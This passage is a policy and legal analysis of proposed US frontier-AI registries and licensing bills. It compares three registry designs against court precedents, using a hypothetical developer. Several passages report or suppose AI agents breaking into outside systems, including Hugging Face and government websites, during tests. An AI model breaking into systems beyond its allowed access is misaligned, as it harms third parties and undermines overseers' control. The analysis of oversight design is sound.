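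King & Spalding point out that the Secure AI Act, S.5061, has no process for resolving disagreements over the National Security Agency's test results and doesn't specify what happens if testing takes longer than 21 days. The bill also doesn't specify how a company would take part in a classified review. These omissions matter less than they would under licensing, because the agency can't block a release. But a bad result stays in the government's files, where the officials who impose export controls might read it.

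The bill is also hard on a developer that honestly believes its model isn't covered. The Attorney General would give Larkfield seven days to comply before seeking a fine of at least $100,000 for each day the model stayed on sale without the guidance that testing produces. Larkfield could hand over the weights within a week, but it couldn't ensure that the agency finished testing them by then.

| | FRONTIER Act emergency order, July text | Secure AI Act (S.5061) | Federal review in practice, late 2026 |
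|---|---|---|---|
| Can officials stop a model? | Yes | No | Effectively yes |
| Reasons | Written finding | Guidance, with no right to contest it | No published standard |
| Time limit | 45 days, then 90, renewable | 21 days | Not public |
| Hearing | Expedited, with the burden on the Secretary | None | None published |

The last column describes the system developers faced in 2026. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, calls it de facto licensing under a framework the administration had not released, which left it unclear which models the framework covers. An ethics watchdog has sued for information about what it calls a "secret de facto regulatory regime" (Law360's *Watchdog Sues To Unmask Feds' 'Secret' Frontier AI Review*). A developer can hardly show that officials misapplied a standard it has not seen. Hashim and colleagues describe the MONITOR Act as in effect formalising this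 approach. A formal system would at least produce an application, a decision and a refusal that a court could review.

The FRONTIER Act would make its emergency order the only way for federal officials to restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk. But an official who cited foreign policy could still impose export controls on a model, as the Commerce Department did with two Anthropic models in June 2026, and the Export Control Reform Act exempts most such decisions from the ordinary rules on court review. Congress could close this gap by requiring the same hearing for any export control on a named model as for an emergency order.

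### Why licensing needs more than registration does

If officials register Larkfield in the wrong tier, it files some unnecessary paperwork but keeps working while it complains. If they wrongly refuse it a licence, or never answer its application, it has to stop. A registry can also come to block people in this way. Being on Kenya's refugee list did little harm to a child in Dadaab until adulthood, when it blocked them from getting an ID card. A compute registry could likewise become a licensing system in practice once cloud providers had to check it before renting out chips.

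American courts require more procedure when more is at stake. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the Supreme Court held that New York could not stop a family's welfare payments without a hearing first, because a family wrongly cut off might have nothing to live on while it appealed. Six years later, in *Mathews v. Eldridge*, the Court let officials stop disability payments before a full hearing. It weighed what the person stood to lose, how likely a mistake was and how far extra procedure would reduce that risk, and what the delay would cost the government.

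Applied to compute, that test gives the graduate student a stronger claim than Larkfield to be heard before a refusal. The check is wrong eleven times out of twelve, one more document would fix most of those mistakes, and the government loses little by letting a small job run for another week. Larkfield has more money at stake, but its lawyers can be in court the next day and the danger may be urgent, so its hearing can come after the refusal if it comes quickly. In *Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining* (1981), the Court allowed inspectors to shut a dangerous coal mine at once, partly because the law required an answer within five days to the owner's request for temporary relief. Five days would be a reasonable deadline to write into the FRONTIER Act.

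Requirements would be stricter if releasing a model counted as speech. Maryland once made cinemas submit films to a board of censors before showing them. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court required the censor to carry the burden of proof, act within a short fixed period and get a prompt ruling from a judge. The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders come fairly close to that standard, but a licensing law with no deadline for decisions would not.

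### Delay against danger

The case for letting officials stop a model has become more concrete. In July 2026 members of both parties introduced a bill allowing the Department of Homeland Security to shut down dangerous AI systems. They cited OpenAI models that had hacked the AI company Hugging Face without anyone intending it (Law360's *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems*). *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that companies disclosed more cases in September of AI agents breaking into outside systems, including government websites, during tests. That month OpenAI paused training of its most capable models, so at least one developer accepts that a delay can be worthwhile.

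Suppose each day's delay costs Larkfield and its customers $5 million, so that a 45-day order costs $225 million. If the order would prevent an accident costing $1 billion, the bottom of the bill's range, it is worth its cost only if the accident was at least 22.5 per cent likely. For a $100 billion disaster, 0.225 per cent is enough. If officials could reach a sound decision in ten days instead of 45, the 22.5 per cent threshold would fall to 5 per cent. A faster hearing therefore helps the government as well as the developer, because officials can then justify a precautionary stop on weaker evidence.

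An accident involving a model that officials had approved would be front-page news, while few people would notice if a useful model arrived three months late. An office left to itself will tend to delay, so a licensing statute needs a deadline and a rule for what happens when the office misses it.

That rule should depend on whether anyone can undo the release. If Larkfield sells access to a model on its own servers, it can switch the model off later, so a missed deadline could reasonably count as permission. If it publishes the weights for anyone to download, no later order can retrieve them, so the better default is a short extension that only a judge can grant. Congress would have to draft that part with particular care. *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet* (Thorlin, 2026) argues that a series of Supreme Court rulings has left the federal government only a narrow path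 to regulating open-weight models.

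## Three registry designs tested against the rulings

A drafter can't choose a registry's fields, storage and appeal route separately, because each choice limits the others. An office that holds only hashes has almost no entries to correct, and one that holds model weights needs much better security than one that holds names. Each of the three designs below therefore covers all three choices.

All three designs cover developers that have spent at least $1 billion on AI in three years or that start a training run above 10²⁶ operations. Larkfield meets both conditions. Each design also requires an act of Congress, because creating a register by presidential order would repeat Ramos's mistake.

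### The designs

The *full file* design stores everything at one federal agency. Before releasing a model, a developer submits its name, owners, compute figure, architecture, sources of training data, test results, security plan and weights. The agency's testers use the file, and other agencies and approved outside testers can use it too. The agency deletes the weights 90 days after release and the rest five years after the developer withdraws the model. A developer that thinks its model isn't covered can appeal to the agency and then to a court.

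The closest bill is the U.S. Senate's *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026*, although it splits the work between NIST and the NSA and sets no deletion date for the weights. A related bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would make the largest developers submit models to the Energy Department for testing, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. Outside AI, the Federal Select Agent Program registers organisations that handle dangerous germs and toxins. According to McKernon and colleagues, the program records who has access to each substance and how the organisation protects it, and inspectors check this information.

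The *short list* publishes only developers' names. Each developer also files one confidential page with the Commerce Department, giving its main owners, a contact person, the compute used and start date for each run above 10²⁶ operations, the security standard it meets, and who verified that. Only the registry's staff may read the page, and only to choose models for testing or respond to an incident. They delete a contact's details when that person leaves the job, publish the compute figure six months after release, and delete the rest after five years. A developer that disputes an entry gets a written answer within ten days and can then go to court. The FRONTIER Act's list and the EU's notification duty resemble this design.

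With *local records*, developers keep their own training logs, test results and security plans, and cloud providers keep each large customer's identity and chip-hours. Every day they send the regulator a hash of that day's records. The regulator can open a file only with a written order that names the company and the reason, and the company can ask a judge to cancel the order before the file is opened. Companies keep their records for as long as the model is in use, plus five years, which is the FRONTIER Act's rule for audit reports.

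No AI register works this way yet, but banks keep customer files on similar terms. Heim and colleagues point out that aviation rules similarly require airlines to keep passenger records, verify identities and sometimes refuse boarding.

### Fifteen answers

No court has ruled on any of these designs. In the table, R means a court decided a similar point about another kind of record, E means the answer is based on something that happened to another register, and I means the answer is an inference.

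| Question | Full file | Short list | Local records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would the authority hold? | Probably, but the weights are doubtful (I) | Yes (R) | Yes, if a judge can review an order first (R) |
| Is each field needed? | No, though an American court may not ask (R) | Nearly; the owners' names are arguable (I) | Yes, since companies mostly keep these records anyway (R) |
| What would one breach expose? | Working models and security gaps across the industry (E) | Contacts, owners and compute figures (E) | One company's file, or a set of hashes (I) |
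| Can uses widen without a new law? | Easily (E) | Yes, unless the act names the uses (E) | Slowly, one order at a time (I) |
| Can a wrong entry be corrected? | A name can, a bad test result hardly (I) | Within days (I) | By filing a correction beside the original (I) |

The whole bottom row is inference, because the ID rulings on wrong entries protected people who had lost food, medical care or citizenship papers, and applying those rulings to a compute figure is a stretch.

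For plain registration, the short list ranks first, local records second, and the full file last. The first two would switch places if the registry covered every customer who rents chips, because the one-page filings would then add up to a large central file on individuals.

### Would the full file survive in court?

An American judge would probably start with *Whalen*, which let New York keep the names of patients prescribed certain drugs because it guarded them well. *Monsanto* also helps the government, since a company that knows the terms when it files has a weak claim later. But Larkfield would hand over its product itself, not just test data about it as Monsanto did. That is closer to *Horne*, where raisin growers had to give up part of their crop, although the agency would take only a copy and Larkfield could keep selling the model.

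The Secure AI Act requires NIST to write rules that let a provider contest the need to register, but during the dispute it doesn't suspend the separate duty to give the NSA the model. A provider that contested registration and withheld its weights would risk a fine of at least $100,000 a day, much like the hotelier in *Patel*, who had to comply or face arrest. One sentence pausing the fine during the dispute would solve this. The fine applies only to withholding the model, and the bill, oddly, sets none for failing to register.

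Its timetable is also awkward because the registry must open within 90 days of the act, while the board that decides how to identify dangerous capabilities has 120 days to hold its first meeting. Developers might therefore have to register models for a month or more before anyone had worked out how to tell which ones belong on the registry. Puno made a similar objection to the Philippine order. Congress could avoid the problem by naming a few capabilities in the act and letting the board refine them.

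Model weights are the field most likely to fail the proportionality test, because *Comdribus* counts against routine demands. Under *Whalen*, an American agency would not have to pass that test, so the full file looks considerably safer in a US court than in the EU Court of Justice.

If developers won in Europe, a breach would also do less damage. An intruder who stayed for two days, as one did in the chemical register, would have time to copy two models the size of Larkfield's. A slower connection would not protect the industry's security plans.

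The Secure AI Act would also let the file's uses grow without a vote. It would open the NSA's test-bed to other federal agencies that pay their share of the cost. Operators of critical infrastructure and the companies that build their software could use it before a model's release. Some of those companies may also train models, so a competitor could test Larkfield's model before Larkfield's customers saw it. The NSA's director would write the terms of use for researchers, and a later director could loosen them.

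### How a short list gets longer

The FRONTIER Act shows how a short list can turn into something close to a full file. The July text from the U.S. House of Representatives requires more than its sponsors' summary describes. As in California, a developer that redacts a published report must explain the redaction and keep the hidden text for five years. The developer must also send the Under Secretary an unredacted copy, which might describe how Larkfield prevents its model from helping to build a weapon. Another clause gives the Under Secretary only a redacted version of the annual audit, and Congress will have to reconcile the two clauses.

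The text limits incident and risk reports to officials with a specific need to know, but that limit doesn't cover unredacted copies or registration statements. State attorneys general who opt in would also receive the incident and risk reports. A registry could avoid most of this exposure by having developers keep the unredacted text and send a hash of it.

Owners' names are the field most open to dispute. The FRONTIER Act's 5 per cent rule applies only to private developers, and a listed company would name only majority owners. *Congress moves at tech pace*, an analysis of the bill, interprets it as letting at least the Commerce Department know who owns each developer. The bill's text keeps contact details off the public list but doesn't make clear whether owners' names appear there.

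Coverage is more likely to shrink than to grow. According to a summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, the Under Secretary could raise the compute, revenue and spending thresholds by rule. The summary mentions no power to lower them. An official who disliked the registry could therefore gradually remove developers from it by raising the thresholds, without needing an exemption clause like the one that greatly narrowed the Corporate Transparency Act.

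Ending a duty to file doesn't delete the records already filed. More than a year after the Treasury exempted American companies from that act, an amendment in the U.S. House of Representatives (2026) proposed giving FinCEN 90 days to delete their owners' details. A registry statute should require deletion of the records whenever the duty to file ends, including when an official ends it.

### Where local records are weak

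Local records do well on breach risk because they add almost nothing for a thief to steal. Daily hashes from forty developers and ten cloud providers would total little more than a megabyte a year, and nobody could reconstruct a training log from them.

The protection against wider use depends entirely on the orders. If the regulator issued 400 orders a year with the same paragraph of reasons, it would gradually build a central file. Publishing the number of orders, and how many a judge cancelled, would make this visible.

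Corrections are clumsy. Suppose Larkfield's log for 4 May counts a day's work twice. Editing the log would break its match with the hash, so Larkfield has to file a corrected log with a new hash and keep both versions. This is a nuisance for an honest company, but without it someone could quietly rewrite the log.

### A Friday night emergency

Suppose that at nine on a Friday night a model that Larkfield has not yet released starts breaking into other companies' computers.

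Under the full file, the agency might have a copy to test over the weekend, but only if the model was close to release. The Secure AI Act's duty begins 21 days before a model goes on sale, so a model that a developer used only internally would never reach the NSA. The weights also wouldn't show where copies of the model were running.

With the short list, officials would know whom to call and roughly how large the model was, and they would learn the rest from Larkfield. The FRONTIER Act gives a developer 72 hours to report a loss of control, so Larkfield would have until Monday night. If someone might die, it would have 24 hours to tell law enforcement. *Congress moves at tech pace* notes that an earlier draft bill allowed 15 days, and objects that officials would see a lot but could act only on large events. A break-in that threatened $20 million in damage would fall well short of the bill's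 threshold for an emergency order.

Outside verifiers would help only with the biggest companies. A verification organisation would have to refer any imminent catastrophic risk it found to the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours, but a developer needs a verifier only after spending $10 billion on AI in three years. Larkfield has spent $2 billion, so it would not need one.

Local records are the slowest to use, because officials can't spot a problem from a hash and getting an order takes time. The statute could let officials copy the records immediately and keep the copy sealed until a judge ruled, as in the Norwegian tax case. Because Larkfield rents its chips, the cloud company could also cut off its access, one of the roles Heim and colleagues propose for providers.

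All three designs are weak when a developer owns its data centre, because nobody outside could check its records. It could register one model in the full file while running a stronger one internally. It could understate its compute on the short list. Under local records, it would write both the developer's log and the provider's.

A register of data centres would help, but it could miss relevant sites if its threshold were too high. The U.S. Congress' *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (2024), an earlier bill that would have put models, chips and cloud services under one office, would have covered data centres capable of 10²⁰ operations a second. A building that held only Larkfield's 50,000 chips would have half that capacity, so it would not be covered even though it could complete Larkfield's run.

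### If the registry has to support licensing

The short list ranks last under licensing, because an official can't approve a model from just its name and a compute figure. The full file does better, since it holds the evidence a decision needs. But local records do best if government evaluators work inside the companies, as the draft SAFE AI Act proposes. The evaluators could test the model on site and take away a short decision file containing the results, the reasons and a hash of the version they tested. A court reviewing a refusal would need that file, so a licensing office can't rely on hashes alone. This ranking is an inference, though the need for reasons and a prompt hearing rests on rulings such as *Freedman*.

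Licensing a training run is a different problem because the weights don't exist yet. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) describes a path from advance notice to compulsory risk assessment and eventually to approval of individual runs, as regulators already approve rocket launches. Larkfield would have to forecast that a model it had not built would be acceptably safe, and American courts are wary of forcing companies to state opinions. Approval would be easier to defend if it depended on facts, such as the planned compute and the security of the building.

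The draft SAFE AI Act would go further. Hashim and colleagues report that it would let the Commerce Department's testing centre, CAISI, enforce limits on how fast companies' models gain capabilities. A single filing before release can't show a rate of growth, so officials would need test results at regular intervals. Dated hashes would let them check that a developer had not rewritten earlier results.

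Staffing may decide the matter before a court does. If forty developers each released four models a year and each test took 21 days, officials would be testing about nine models on any given day. Developers seem to see the need for this capacity. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) describes a blueprint in which a leading developer proposed a stronger CAISI.

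### If it has to verify an international agreement

Under a treaty, a registry has to convince a rival government, which has no reason to trust a short list that another country's companies filled in themselves. The full file would be more convincing, but no government is likely to let a rival examine its companies' best models. Local records therefore rank first, provided that the treaty adds a chip register and inspections.

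Belfield proposes an international agency that would check each country's rules, and countries that failed would lose access to advanced chips. Each chip would also have a unique identifier, and auditors would follow it from owner to owner and make random checks. This is more practical than it sounds, because many of the steps in making AI chips are each done by only one to three companies.

Auditors could also check whether chips are busy without learning what they compute. They would send a puzzle to a random chip, and if the answer came back late, the chip might be doing undeclared work. Suppose a data centre reports 10,000 chips as idle but secretly trains a model on 2,000 of them. If the auditors test 30 at random, they have about a 1 in 800 chance (0.8³⁰) of missing every busy chip. If only 200 chips were busy, the auditors would miss them all more than half the time, but at 10¹⁵ operations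 a second each, those chips would need nearly sixteen years to reach 10²⁶ operations.

The test can't distinguish training from ordinary customer traffic on chips that the owner reports as busy, and it can't cover unregistered chips. Belfield also assumes that compute will keep driving progress, and concedes that better algorithms would weaken the case. Kaplan's figures for Anthropic's 2026 models suggest that this has already begun.

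The ID rulings offer little guidance on this, because they concern a state and its own population. The nearest precedent is the Prüm system for DNA searches. A treaty body could work the same way, first learning that a country's total didn't add up and only then asking which company was responsible. Larkfield would still need a way to challenge that request in its own courts, because a foreign inspector's visit exposes it to the same risks as a domestic one and leaves it with fewer remedies.
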